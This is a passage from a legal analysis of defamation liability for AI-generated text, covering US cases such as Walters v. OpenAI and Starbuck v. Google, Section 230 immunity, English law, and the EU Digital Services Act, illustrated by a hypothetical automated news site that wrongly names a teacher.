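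Cason first held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as stating facts. ChatGPT had repeatedly shown Riehl warnings that it could be wrong, and its training data ended before the lawsuit began. Riehl had seen it make things up before and did not believe the answer. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), presents the disclaimers and Riehl's disbelief as the core of the ruling.

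The second ground was fault, and Walters lost on both standards. On negligence, he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, arguing instead that it was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent things. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since the developer would be liable for its model's mistakes however much care it took. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025), Cason found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, both in reducing hallucinations and in warning users about them.

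Cason also classed Walters as a public figure, partly because his radio programme drew 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment. Walters therefore had to prove actual malice, and nothing suggested that anyone at OpenAI had known the answer would probably be false. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to prevent such errors as industry-leading, and Walters did not call an expert in reply.

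Lastly, Walters could not recover damages. He had admitted in a deposition that he suffered no actual loss, and he could not get punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction. He could not get presumed damages either, because the subject was of public concern and he had not shown actual malice. Bar and Bench also reports that the court found nobody had published the statement, because Riehl never passed it on. Other accounts of the ruling don't mention this finding, and ChatGPT's answer to Riehl would ordinarily count as publication.

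Commentators disagree about the decision's significance. Eric Goldman, an internet-law professor, thinks the claim was so weak that the decision offers limited guidance (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). He is also uneasy about measuring care by industry standards, because a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets its own. Clay Calvert, writing for AEI, a Washington think tank, defends the outcome, arguing that it gives AI companies a reason to be open about their products' faults.

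The ruling on disclaimers could matter most to operators, who can add a disclaimer to every page for free. Volokh doubts that disclaimers work. Newspaper readers know that newspapers make mistakes but are still entitled to take a story as fact. The same is true of chatbot users if the context would lead a reasonable reader to believe the answer. Much of Cason's reasoning depended on Riehl, who knew the tool, had the real complaint and saw the warnings during the same conversation. A parent who finds the article about the teacher through a search engine has none of those advantages. A disclaimer at the foot of the page that AI wrote the article and may have made mistakes would probably not stop that parent from believing it. A claimant could also use the disclaimer to show that the operator knew about the risk.

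### *Starbuck v. Google*

Unlike Walters, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, complained before suing. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist, and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Starbuck posted again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its Gemini product that month. On 31 July and 12 August 2025, Starbuck sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

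The lawsuit, filed in Delaware in October 2025, lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October. Google does not argue that any of them is true. About half concern sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor. Four say Starbuck took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others describe invented criminal convictions, a fictitious ex-wife who had accused Starbuck of abuse, and false claims of military service. The last says Starbuck shot a man in the leg.

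On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused Google's request to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At the earliest stage of a lawsuit, a Delaware court accepts the claimant's allegations and asks only whether success is possible. Google assumed for its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on that question and referred to the "murky waters" of defamation law in this area.

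On publication, Google objected that Starbuck had not said who received the statements. Starbuck alleged that they had reached family members and colleagues, and that two strangers had asked in person about things Google's AI had told them. The complaint also relied on AI output stating that the AI had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot that, by Starbuck's own account, constantly made things up. Adams thought the figure might be right and let it stand. Google has the stronger argument on this point, because a chatbot can invent a user count as easily as a conviction. Starbuck will need server records or witnesses to prove how many users received the statements.

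Adams distinguished *Walters*, which was decided after the parties had exchanged evidence. Google's disclaimers were not part of the complaint, so she could not tell what they said or which users had seen them. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. A Delaware claimant might therefore get further than Walters did even if the only reader was someone like Riehl, though a court could still find that no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact.

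The parties agreed for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he had to allege actual malice. Adams allowed the claim to continue because of the earlier complaints, the invented sources that the AI cited, and alleged AI output stating that Google had deliberately biased the model against people like Starbuck. She called the bias theory "sensational" but would not reject it before seeing evidence. A chatbot's output about its own design is poor evidence, because a model tends to produce the answers that a user's questions suggest.

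The letters are much stronger evidence. Both came before all 22 statements. Google complained that Starbuck had not disclosed their contents, but Adams noted that Google had not produced the letters either. She said Starbuck could win, for example, if the letters identified the same claims and reached the people responsible for policing the AI's output, and those people could have acted but did nothing. Google argued that its lawyers were not those people. Adams replied that hardly any case law explains how to attribute knowledge to individuals when an AI produced the statement, and that teams build such tools.

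The list of 22 statements shows how specific a warning may have to be. If the letters mentioned the Capitol claim, Google had a specific claim to look for, and its tools allegedly repeated it four times in two weeks. The shooting appears on the list only once, in October, and the letters could have warned of it only if an earlier answer had included it. On a strict reading of *St. Amant*, knowing that a tool invents crimes about Starbuck is not the same as doubting its next accusation. But a new accusation against Starbuck must be far more likely to be false than an average answer, and anyone at Google who read the letters would know that. A jury could reasonably treat that knowledge as serious doubt.

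Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume damages. Adams held that the alleged emotional distress, including fear of a violent attack on Starbuck's family, was enough under Tennessee law, so she didn't have to choose between the two states' laws. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as about Bard, but Bard's answers serve only as evidence of what Google knew. Starbuck had dropped a similar case against Meta, according to the same article.

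### Wolf River Electric

The third case is most like the teacher's. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company that installs solar panels, says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River for misleading customers. The summaries linked to several sources, none of which contained this claim, according to the complaint. On 5 March 2025 a customer raised these reports with the company. Its chief executive explained that they were false, but the customer still cancelled a contract worth $150,000.

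Walters lacked this kind of proof. Wolf River says it also lost other business in the same way. Volokh, in *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, considers Wolf River's claim much stronger than earlier ones because the company seems not to be a public figure and can point to real losses. If it is a private figure, it needs to prove only negligence to recover for those losses.

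The total is harder to believe. In March 2025 the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and by June it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. It will have to connect those damages to the summaries, customer by customer or through some statistical method.

Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, but in January 2026 the federal judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it. Google had known since the March letter that the claim was far above the $75,000 federal minimum. Bryan did not consider whether Google was at fault, leaving that question to the state court.

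### England: no proof of fault, but proof of harm

In English law, a claimant doesn't have to prove fault or falsity, but under the Defamation Act 2013 must show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. A business must show serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) the UK Supreme Court held that serious harm depends on the statement's actual effect, so alarming words are not enough if hardly anyone read them. The law blog Inforrm points out that a claimant in Walters's position would probably fail, because the only reader did not believe the accusation. The teacher has a much better case, since people in her town read the article and know her.

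The older Defamation Act 1996 gives a defence to someone who took reasonable care, had no reason to believe they were contributing to a libel, and was not the statement's author, editor or commercial publisher. A web host might qualify, but the company that runs the news site could not, however much care went into its software, because its business is issuing material to the public.

The operator could also try the 2013 Act's public-interest defence, which requires a reasonable belief that publishing the statement was in the public interest. An English operator that had no thoughts about the article would have trouble proving that belief, although the same lack of thought protects an American operator from a finding of actual malice.

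### The teacher before and after she complains

Until she complains, the teacher's American case rests on negligence. Unlike Walters, she should bring evidence of what careful publishers do. A newspaper editor could testify that reporters confirm a defendant's age, address or middle name before they identify anyone, and a programmer could explain how little it would cost to make the software compare dates of birth. The operator may reply that the right comparison is with other automated sites, none of which check. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without radios, holding that a whole industry can be careless. The reply is stronger in states that measure negligence by the customs of the profession, though a company that presents its pages as news would have difficulty arguing that journalists' customs don't apply to it.

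She will also need evidence of injury. Volokh notes that most states do not require a particular financial loss, but the *Gertz* limit on negligence claims still applies. Evidence that she was suspended from her job would be enough, as would testimony from parents who thought less of her.

She would have little chance of proving actual malice at this stage unless the operator already had reason to distrust its matching software. The best evidence would be complaints from other people the software had confused with defendants. A single complaint might show only that software makes mistakes, but after twenty about the same fault, the operator would find it hard to claim it had no doubts about the next match.

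Suppose she emails the site on the afternoon of publication and attaches the court record, which gives the other woman's date of birth. If someone reads the email and takes the page down that evening, the operator is still liable for negligence, though in many states a prompt retraction reduces the damages. If someone reads it and does nothing, a court may treat the refusal to correct as supporting evidence of malice, but she will find malice hard to prove because the article was published before anyone had heard from her.

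Her case is much stronger if the software repeats the story. A week later it might post an article about the defendant's first court appearance, again with the teacher's name and school. By then the operator has the document that disproves the accusation and could have stopped the second article by filtering for her name. She could plausibly claim presumed and punitive damages for that article, even in a state that treats her as a public official.

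An email that nobody opens is a harder case. Under *Sullivan*, the operator can argue that the complaint only sat in its files. But an operator that publishes 2,000 articles a day and leaves its complaints address unattended looks more like the newspaper in *Harte-Hanks* than does one that simply chose not to hire a reviewer, because people who write to that address are offering it information about particular articles. A small operator may also find it harder than Google to blame a gap between departments, since in a one-person company a letter that reaches the owner has reached the person responsible for the publication.

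The teacher should therefore complain in writing, identify the page and the false statement, attach the record, and send copies to every address she can find, including the owner's. She should also explicitly ask for a retraction, because Walters did not and so could not recover punitive damages in Georgia.

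## Whether US platform immunity covers AI-written text

In the United States, Section 230 protects the company that hosts the news site even after a complaint. If the teacher emailed the company and its staff saw from the court record that the article was false, they could still leave it online and owe her nothing. To get the same protection, the operator and the developer would each have to show that the article came from someone else.

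### The text of the statute

The main provision in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that gives many people access to a server, including web hosts, social networks and ordinary websites. An information content provider is any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

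A defendant therefore has to show that it provides or uses such a service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that somebody else provided the information. The operator of a news site meets the first condition by running a website, and a defamation claim nearly always meets the second, so the dispute is about the third. More than one person can be a content provider of the same text, so a defendant who helped to create it isn't immune just because someone else did most of the work.

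Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law or certain sex-trafficking claims. None of these exceptions helps the teacher or the parent who followed the fever article. The statute overrides state defamation and negligence law where they conflict with it.

### From Prodigy to Roommates.com

CompuServe escaped liability in 1991 for a newsletter it carried because it had not reviewed the contents. Its rival Prodigy lost in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), after an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy promoted itself as a family service and removed offensive posts, and a New York trial judge held that this editorial control made it a publisher. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the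 western states, quotes an earlier description of such rulings as "a perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content". Congress passed Section 230 to remove that incentive.

This history gives little support to the operator of an unreviewed pipeline. Congress wanted to stop courts from penalising companies that review other people's posts, but this operator publishes its own articles without reviewing them.

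The first appeals court to interpret Section 230 read it broadly. In April 1995 an unknown person posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran had nothing to do with them and was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained, but more posts appeared, and he sued the company for acting too slowly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) the Fourth Circuit held that a distributor's liability is a kind of publisher's liability, so Section 230 bars both, even after the service has been notified of the content. The judges feared that a service liable after notice would delete anything anyone complained about.

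Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described two common criticisms of this history to a Senate committee (Carson 2026, *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*). Some critics think the separate provision that protects good-faith removal of posts would have been enough to correct the Prodigy decision. Others accept the statute but think *Zeran* was wrong to abolish the distributor rule.

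*Zeran* matters most when the operator can't be found. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a divided California Supreme Court held that a judge could not order the review site Yelp to remove reviews that a court had already found defamatory in a case against their author. If the news site's owner is as hard to find as the owner of North London News, the teacher may have a good claim but no one to sue.

*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) set the main limit on the immunity. The site made every user answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children, then used the answers to decide who saw which listings. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content and so had no immunity for it, but that it kept its immunity for what users wrote in an open comments box. Under the court's test, a service loses protection if it contributes materially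 to what makes the content unlawful.

The judges gave an example that fits AI editing well. A platform keeps its immunity if it corrects a post's spelling or trims its length, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that a named person did not steal some artwork, because that edit turns an innocent message into a libel.

### Whether generated text is someone else's information

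The case for immunity rests partly on the statute's definition of an "access software provider", which counts as an interactive computer service. The term covers companies whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or reorganise or translate it. Congress evidently expected protected services to process other people's words as well as store them. A digest or translation necessarily contains words that the original author didn't write, so those parts of the definition would be nearly pointless if new wording were enough to make a service a content provider.

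Courts have also protected software that restates what others supply. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), fraudulent locksmiths had put false locations on their websites, which search engines turned into pins on a map. The appeals court in Washington held that the pins still conveyed the locksmiths' information. On this argument, a model does something similar on a larger scale, because it works from text other people wrote and produces nothing until prompted. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, extend the cases on neutral tools to generative AI, arguing that a generative tool works the same whether or not its user has an unlawful purpose.

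Access software providers may invoke the statute, but the information must still come from another person or entity. A model is neither, so the text it invents has to be attributed to somebody who built, set up or prompted it. Carson argues that the developer bears significant responsibility because it selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the parameters under which it runs. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, analysing or digesting content. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates the content, according to Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. His later opinion doesn't bind courts, but it closely follows the statute's wording.

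User prompts complicate the question of immunity, because a user who coaxes a chatbot into writing a libel has helped create it. Eric Goldman has suggested that the law might treat the model and the user as co-creators. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) also quotes the legal scholar Jess Miers, who thinks liability is hard to justify when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. Miers expects that AI will eventually need a new kind of immunity. That is a reasonable case for a new law, but it also suggests that the existing law fits AI poorly.

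Nobody outside the company prompts the hypothetical news site, so its operator would have to argue that the developer's model provided the article. The developer would argue that the operator's template and records did. Both would be partly right, and partial responsibility for the article is enough to lose the immunity.

The California Legislature's *CA AR117*, an Assembly resolution, says large technology companies have claimed Section 230 immunity in court for their own chatbots' output. Many AI disputes never reach the immunity question. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that the parties in *Walters* fought over ordinary defamation rules, and that claims about a chatbot's design have also gone ahead without a ruling on Section 230.

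### Four kinds of pipeline

Immunity probably depends on how much the software changes its sources. Copying is the easiest case. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), Ilena Rosenthal, a health activist, had posted someone else's article accusing a doctor of stalking to internet newsgroups, and had posted it again after being warned that it was false. California's highest court held that Section 230 protects individual users who repost material as well as companies. It therefore protects a neighbour who shares the article about the teacher on social media. It also protects a pipeline that republishes other sites' articles word for word, at least from defamation claims, though copyright owners can still sue its operator. The old rule that someone who repeats a libel is as liable as the person who started it has largely stopped applying to people who copy online.

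However, immunity applies only if the source offered the material for the internet. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a man emailed an accusation to the editor of an online newsletter, who published it. The sender said he had never meant it for publication. The Ninth Circuit held that the editor's immunity depended on whether a reasonable person would have thought the email was meant for posting. Police dispatchers speak to officers, so a crime app that publishes a false report from their radio traffic might have no immunity even if it transcribes the traffic perfectly.

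Excerpts usually get the same protection as copies, even when the cuts create a false impression. Colin O'Kroley searched for his name on Google and found a result that placed the words "indecency with a child" just before it. The words came from a different case listed next to his on the same page, and Google's software had cut the text so that the two ran together. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit upheld Google's immunity because Google had only displayed and shortened another site's text. The protection might not extend to a deliberate rewrite, as in the example of the missing "not", but an automatic length limit is very different from that.

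The law is least settled on summaries. Gray and Block's *Beyond the Search Bar* describes chatbots as a cross between a search engine, which links to other people's pages, and a creator of content. If a newspaper libels a mayor and a pipeline like the South Florida Standard's publishes an accurate summary under its own byline, one view is that the operator is immune because everything unlawful in the summary came from the newspaper. The other view is that the operator has written a new defamatory sentence, and its resemblance to an older one is no defence. The first view fits *Roommates.com* better because that case's test concerns the source of the illegality. A judge who looks mainly at who composed the words would choose the second, and at least one judge has come close to doing so.

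An inaccurate summary is easier to classify because the software added the falsehood. If Google's sources contained nothing about a lawsuit against Wolf River Electric, Google cannot attribute the claim to another provider. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the defence that a model only "remixes" its training data should fail if the claimant proves the false information never existed anywhere before. A claimant can rarely prove that about the whole internet, but comparing an article with the few sources a news pipeline used is much easier. Section 230 is also a defence, so the defendant ordinarily has to establish it, and an operator that deletes its source files may be unable to do so.

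The case for immunity is weakest for text the model invented. The wrong dose in the fever article came from the model, so no one outside the pipeline wrote it. The same is true of quotes from people who don't exist.

The article about the teacher falls between these categories. The operator might cite *O'Kroley*, where software also produced a false accusation by putting two true things side by side. But Google displayed fragments of one existing page, and a searcher who clicked the link could see that they belonged to separate cases. The news site published a sentence saying prosecutors had charged this woman, which appeared in neither the court record nor the school's page. A closer comparison is a recent ruling on LiveRamp, a company that sells data about consumers. According to Eric Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, the court treated LiveRamp as the content provider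 of the dossiers it had compiled, although not all the information in them was its own. The libel of the teacher likewise came from matching records to people, which is the operator's own work.

### Meta's advertising tools

The closest ruling so far on generated text is in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about investment scams. Investors said that criminals had used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to draw them into buying a Chinese penny stock whose price the criminals were inflating. Some of the advertisements showed well-known business figures, including Kevin O'Leary of *Shark Tank*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). The investors alleged that Meta's own software, Advantage+ Creative, had generated some of the text and images.

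On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss *Bouck et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* under Section 230. Law360's docket confirms that the case is in the Northern District of California, not the Central District, where Baran and colleagues place it.

In Seeborg's example, a scammer asks the tool for an advertisement promising enormous weekly returns, and the tool adds a line asking whether the reader is tired of living from one pay cheque to the next. The scammer inspired that line but did not write it, and Seeborg called such language "still the creation of Meta". He relied on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), in which a judge had let claims proceed because Meta's tools allegedly optimised the look of fraudulent advertisements. Writing the words was a stronger case for liability than optimising their look. Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*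 (2026) interprets the decision to mean that the immunity covers text a model copies from its index or its user, but not anything new that it produces.

In a companion ruling the same day, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), Seeborg dismissed, with leave to amend, a complaint by financial professionals whose likenesses scammers had used in similar advertisements. The outcome differed because these claimants alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg held that Meta was immune because its tools were neutral and the scammers alone had chosen to lie.

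*Bouck* also touches on what a company knows when only software has looked. Meta reviews advertisements automatically, and Seeborg thought that "even a cursory look" would have raised suspicion of fraud. When Meta replied that no person had looked, he called the answer "confounding", since Meta itself had decided to give the task to software. Goldman fairly objects that Seeborg never explained when a machine's scan amounts to a company's knowledge. *Sullivan* would also make Seeborg's reasoning hard to use in a libel case that requires actual malice. A claimant who needs to prove only negligence could use it, because people decided to let software do all the checking.

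The ruling does not bind other courts, and Seeborg did not find that Meta's tool had written any of the advertisements. He had to assume that the allegations were true, and he described the importance of the tool's contribution as a factual dispute. Baran and colleagues add that he could have reached the same result by calling Meta a "material contributor", without calling it the creator. Claims against a contributor often require proof that it knew of the wrong, whereas a creator can be directly liable for some kinds of false advertising without such proof.

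On 11 June Seeborg dismissed the investors' case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars many class actions that use state law to complain of false statements about securities. If Meta had helped to write the advertisements, as the investors said, their suit was about Meta's own false statements, and the Act applied. The dismissal means no jury will decide in *Bouck* what the tool wrote. The same district court dismissed two similar cases on this ground in July.

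Goldman sees a pattern in which claimants get past Section 230 but then lose for another reason. The teacher does not face that problem, because she has to show that the operator created the statement to defeat the immunity, and the same facts help prove that the operator published it.

### Recommended videos and the cost of a late appeal

Other recent rulings concern software that selects content without writing it. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's "For You" page showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations. The Supreme Court had recently treated a platform's compilation of other people's posts as the platform's own expression for First Amendment purposes. The Third Circuit concluded that recommendations are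 therefore the platform's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover because it protects platforms only for other people's speech.

If choosing a video counts as a company's own speech, a sentence its model wrote must count too. Within the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, the decision could also put at risk pipelines that write nothing, such as a feed that picks other sites' articles and pushes them to readers. The judges noted that TikTok had shown the video without the child requesting it, and that a search might have been different. By that reasoning, a news site that pushes alerts to phones has a weaker claim to immunity than a search engine answering a query.

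Most courts have not followed *Anderson*. The Fourth Circuit protected Facebook's recommendations in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), and a New York appeals court did the same in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), warning of practically unlimited liability for what users post. These decisions give little help to someone whose software writes articles, because in both cases people outside the company had created the posts. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a California federal court found that a platform did not lose its immunity by using AI to moderate posts, but moderating posts is different from writing them.

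The Ninth Circuit's ruling of 10 August 2026 is about procedure, but it may matter more to AI companies than *Anderson* does. In thousands of lawsuits, families, school districts and states accuse Meta and other companies of harming young people, partly through addictive features. The trial judge found that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others go ahead. Meta appealed at once, arguing that the statute protects companies from being sued at all. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, and that a company which loses on it must normally wait until the case ends to appeal. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

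Supporters of the Ninth Circuit ruling welcome earlier access to evidence. The privacy group EPIC notes that companies fight hard to avoid discovery, in which they must hand over internal documents, and can no longer delay it with an immediate appeal. Critics think Section 230's real benefit was early escape from lawsuits, as the title of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) suggests. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services will suffer along with large ones.

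Small hosts may settle weak cases because they can't afford to reach the stage at which an appeal is possible, as the critics point out. But a trial judge can still dismiss a claim against an ordinary web host at the start, and most such claims are easy to dismiss. Companies that generate text are more exposed, because whether a model contributed materially to a falsehood depends on its sources, instructions and drafts, which a judge can seldom assess from the complaint alone. These companies will therefore often lose an early motion to dismiss and then have to produce those records.

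The ruling may also delay an authoritative answer. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026), a law firm note, calls immunity for AI summaries and similar output an "issue of first impression", meaning one that courts had yet to decide. No federal appeals court appears to have decided it since. In the Ninth and Tenth Circuits, a company denied immunity early in a case usually can't appeal until the case ends, while a claimant whose whole case is dismissed can appeal at once. The first appellate decision may well come from a case that the AI company won in the trial court.

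### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to settle the question by statute. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230 immunity from claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Congress Docket's *A bill to waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act* lists no action after the day it was introduced. *Deepfake Liability Act*, from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult-industry association, describes a December 2025 House bill that would take AI-generated content out of Section 230 and let platforms keep their remaining protection only if they deal properly with cyberstalking and violations of intimate privacy. In March 2026 Carson urged senators to pass a clarifying law before a court repeated what he regards as the mistake of *Zeran*.

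The effect of such a law would depend heavily on how it defines what it covers. Carson would keep immunity for a social network that merely hosts posts its users wrote with AI. A bill that excluded all AI-generated content, whoever posted it, could make that network liable for a user's chatbot-written libel, though it would be immune if the user had typed the same words. The network would also have to guess which posts were AI-generated.

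Other bills would repeal Section 230. Ten senators, five from each party, introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) on 17 December 2025. It would repeal the statute two years after becoming law, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee, and Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported in 2026 that it had not reached the floor. A House bill by Harriet Hageman would end Section 230 in December 2026 and also went to committee, according to The Epoch Times' *Lawmakers, Parents Push to Make Suing Tech Firms Easier*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill of March 2026 would repeal Section 230 and impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could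 Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Senators of both parties seemed hesitant about repeal at a hearing that week, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

The measures with better prospects are narrower. Mollenkamp (2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*) reported on 17 November that senators had put a bill on child sexual exploitation into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. The exploitation bill would let more victims sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. The Senate has also passed a bill allowing lawsuits over sexual deepfakes, but the House has not taken it up. Neither bill would help someone whom a news site falsely accused of theft. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and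 Durbin, a sponsor of several of them, is retiring.

Repealing Section 230 would change little between the teacher and the operator, because the article is very probably the operator's own content already. It would matter to the host and to people who copy the story, who would have to rely on older defamation law and the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* expects the First Amendment to block some claims over other people's content, though probably fewer than the statute does. Without the statute, a host that ignored the teacher's email could be liable. The host would have an equally strong reason to act on an email from a man whom the site had accurately reported as charged with theft.

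## Whether the EU's hosting exemption covers AI-written text

In the European Union, the company that hosts the news site could not safely ignore the teacher's email. The EU exempts a host from liability only until it learns that something it stores is illegal, and after that only if it acts quickly. As in the United States, the exemption covers only material that other people supply, so the operator would again have to show that somebody else supplied the article.

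### Articles 4 to 6 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Its Articles 4 to 6 carried over rules from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, so court decisions on the directive still matter. Article 4 protects companies that only transmit data, such as broadband providers, provided they do not start the transmission, choose who receives it or change its contents. Article 5 protects temporary copies that make transmission faster. Article 6, the hosting exemption, protects a service that stores information at a user's request.

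For damages claims, a host must also quickly remove or block the content if it merely knows facts that make the illegality apparent. Every host must offer an easy electronic way to report content. Under Article 16, a report gives the host actual knowledge if the report is precise and reasoned enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

Governments may not order hosts to monitor everything they store. A host does not lose the exemption for looking for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. This rule avoids the problem the Prodigy ruling created in the United States. Article 6(4) also leaves courts free to order a host to end or prevent an infringement, even if the host owes no damages.

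These articles only remove liability, so a claimant needs another law to establish it. For defamation, that is national law, which varies widely. In France, for example, a claimant usually has only three months from publication to sue. The EU regulation on which country's law applies to most non-contractual claims excludes defamation, so each country also uses its own rules to decide which law applies.

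### Passive and active services

The EU Court of Justice has added a condition that Article 6 does not state. In *Google France* (2010), a case about advertisers who bought other companies' trade marks as search keywords, it held that the exemption depends on whether the service's role is technical, automatic and passive, so that it neither knows nor controls what it stores. It told national courts to consider whether Google had helped to write the advertisements. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court held that a marketplace takes an active role if it helps sellers optimise or promote their offers. But in a 2021 case about YouTube, it found that automatically indexing uploads and recommending videos did not by itself give the company knowledge of particular infringements.

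The passivity test applies only to information that a user provided, and the news site has no users who send it articles. Recital 18, part of the DSA's introductory text, excludes from the exemption information that comes from the service itself, including anything developed under its editorial responsibility. The operator therefore can't qualify by showing that its pipeline runs unsupervised and that no one at the company knows what the articles contain.

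Copying is riskier in the EU than in the United States. Section 230 probably protects a pipeline that republishes other sites' articles word for word, but the DSA probably does not, because the publishers never asked the pipeline to store their articles. A newsletter like Patch's could claim the exemption for a resident's announcement that it prints unchanged. If software rewrites the announcement, the operator has to argue that the new text is still the resident's information. German courts have recently considered a similar question about Google.

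### The Munich judgment

The fullest ruling so far came from LG München I, one of Munich's two regional courts, on 28 May 2026. The claimants were a publishing house and a subsidiary. In January someone had searched Google for the name of the publishing house's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview above the results stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It also stated that the shop lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed its name and web address to make itself harder to trace.

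Google's software had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that had nothing to do with the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company, which suggests that the software could distinguish the two.

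Google relied on a 2018 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about ordinary search results. The court held that a search engine merely makes other people's pages easier to find, so it has to act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation. The Munich judges gave several reasons for treating AI Overviews differently.

The judges first considered the form of the overview, which answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under headings that no source used, and ended with advice. More importantly, it made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as that the publishers were connected to the dubious companies. The judges attributed all of this to Google because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and alone had influence over the algorithms.

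The Munich judges then considered what Google could have done about the mistake. A search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and usually can't investigate what they wrote. But Google could compare its summary with the source pages without contacting anyone. The Federal Court had protected search engines partly because nobody could use the internet without them. The Munich judges pointed out that AI summaries aren't indispensable in this way, because a list of links already meets that need.

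Google also argued that users could check the links themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a person who makes a false statement is normally liable for it even if further research would have exposed it. German courts already apply this to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overview was self-contained and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the benefit Google claimed for it.

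The judges concluded that Google was not acting merely as a host and could not invoke Article 6. Their last reason was that the publishers would otherwise have had no adequate remedy, since they had no claim against the owners of the linked pages. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a falsehood that took some effort to recognise.

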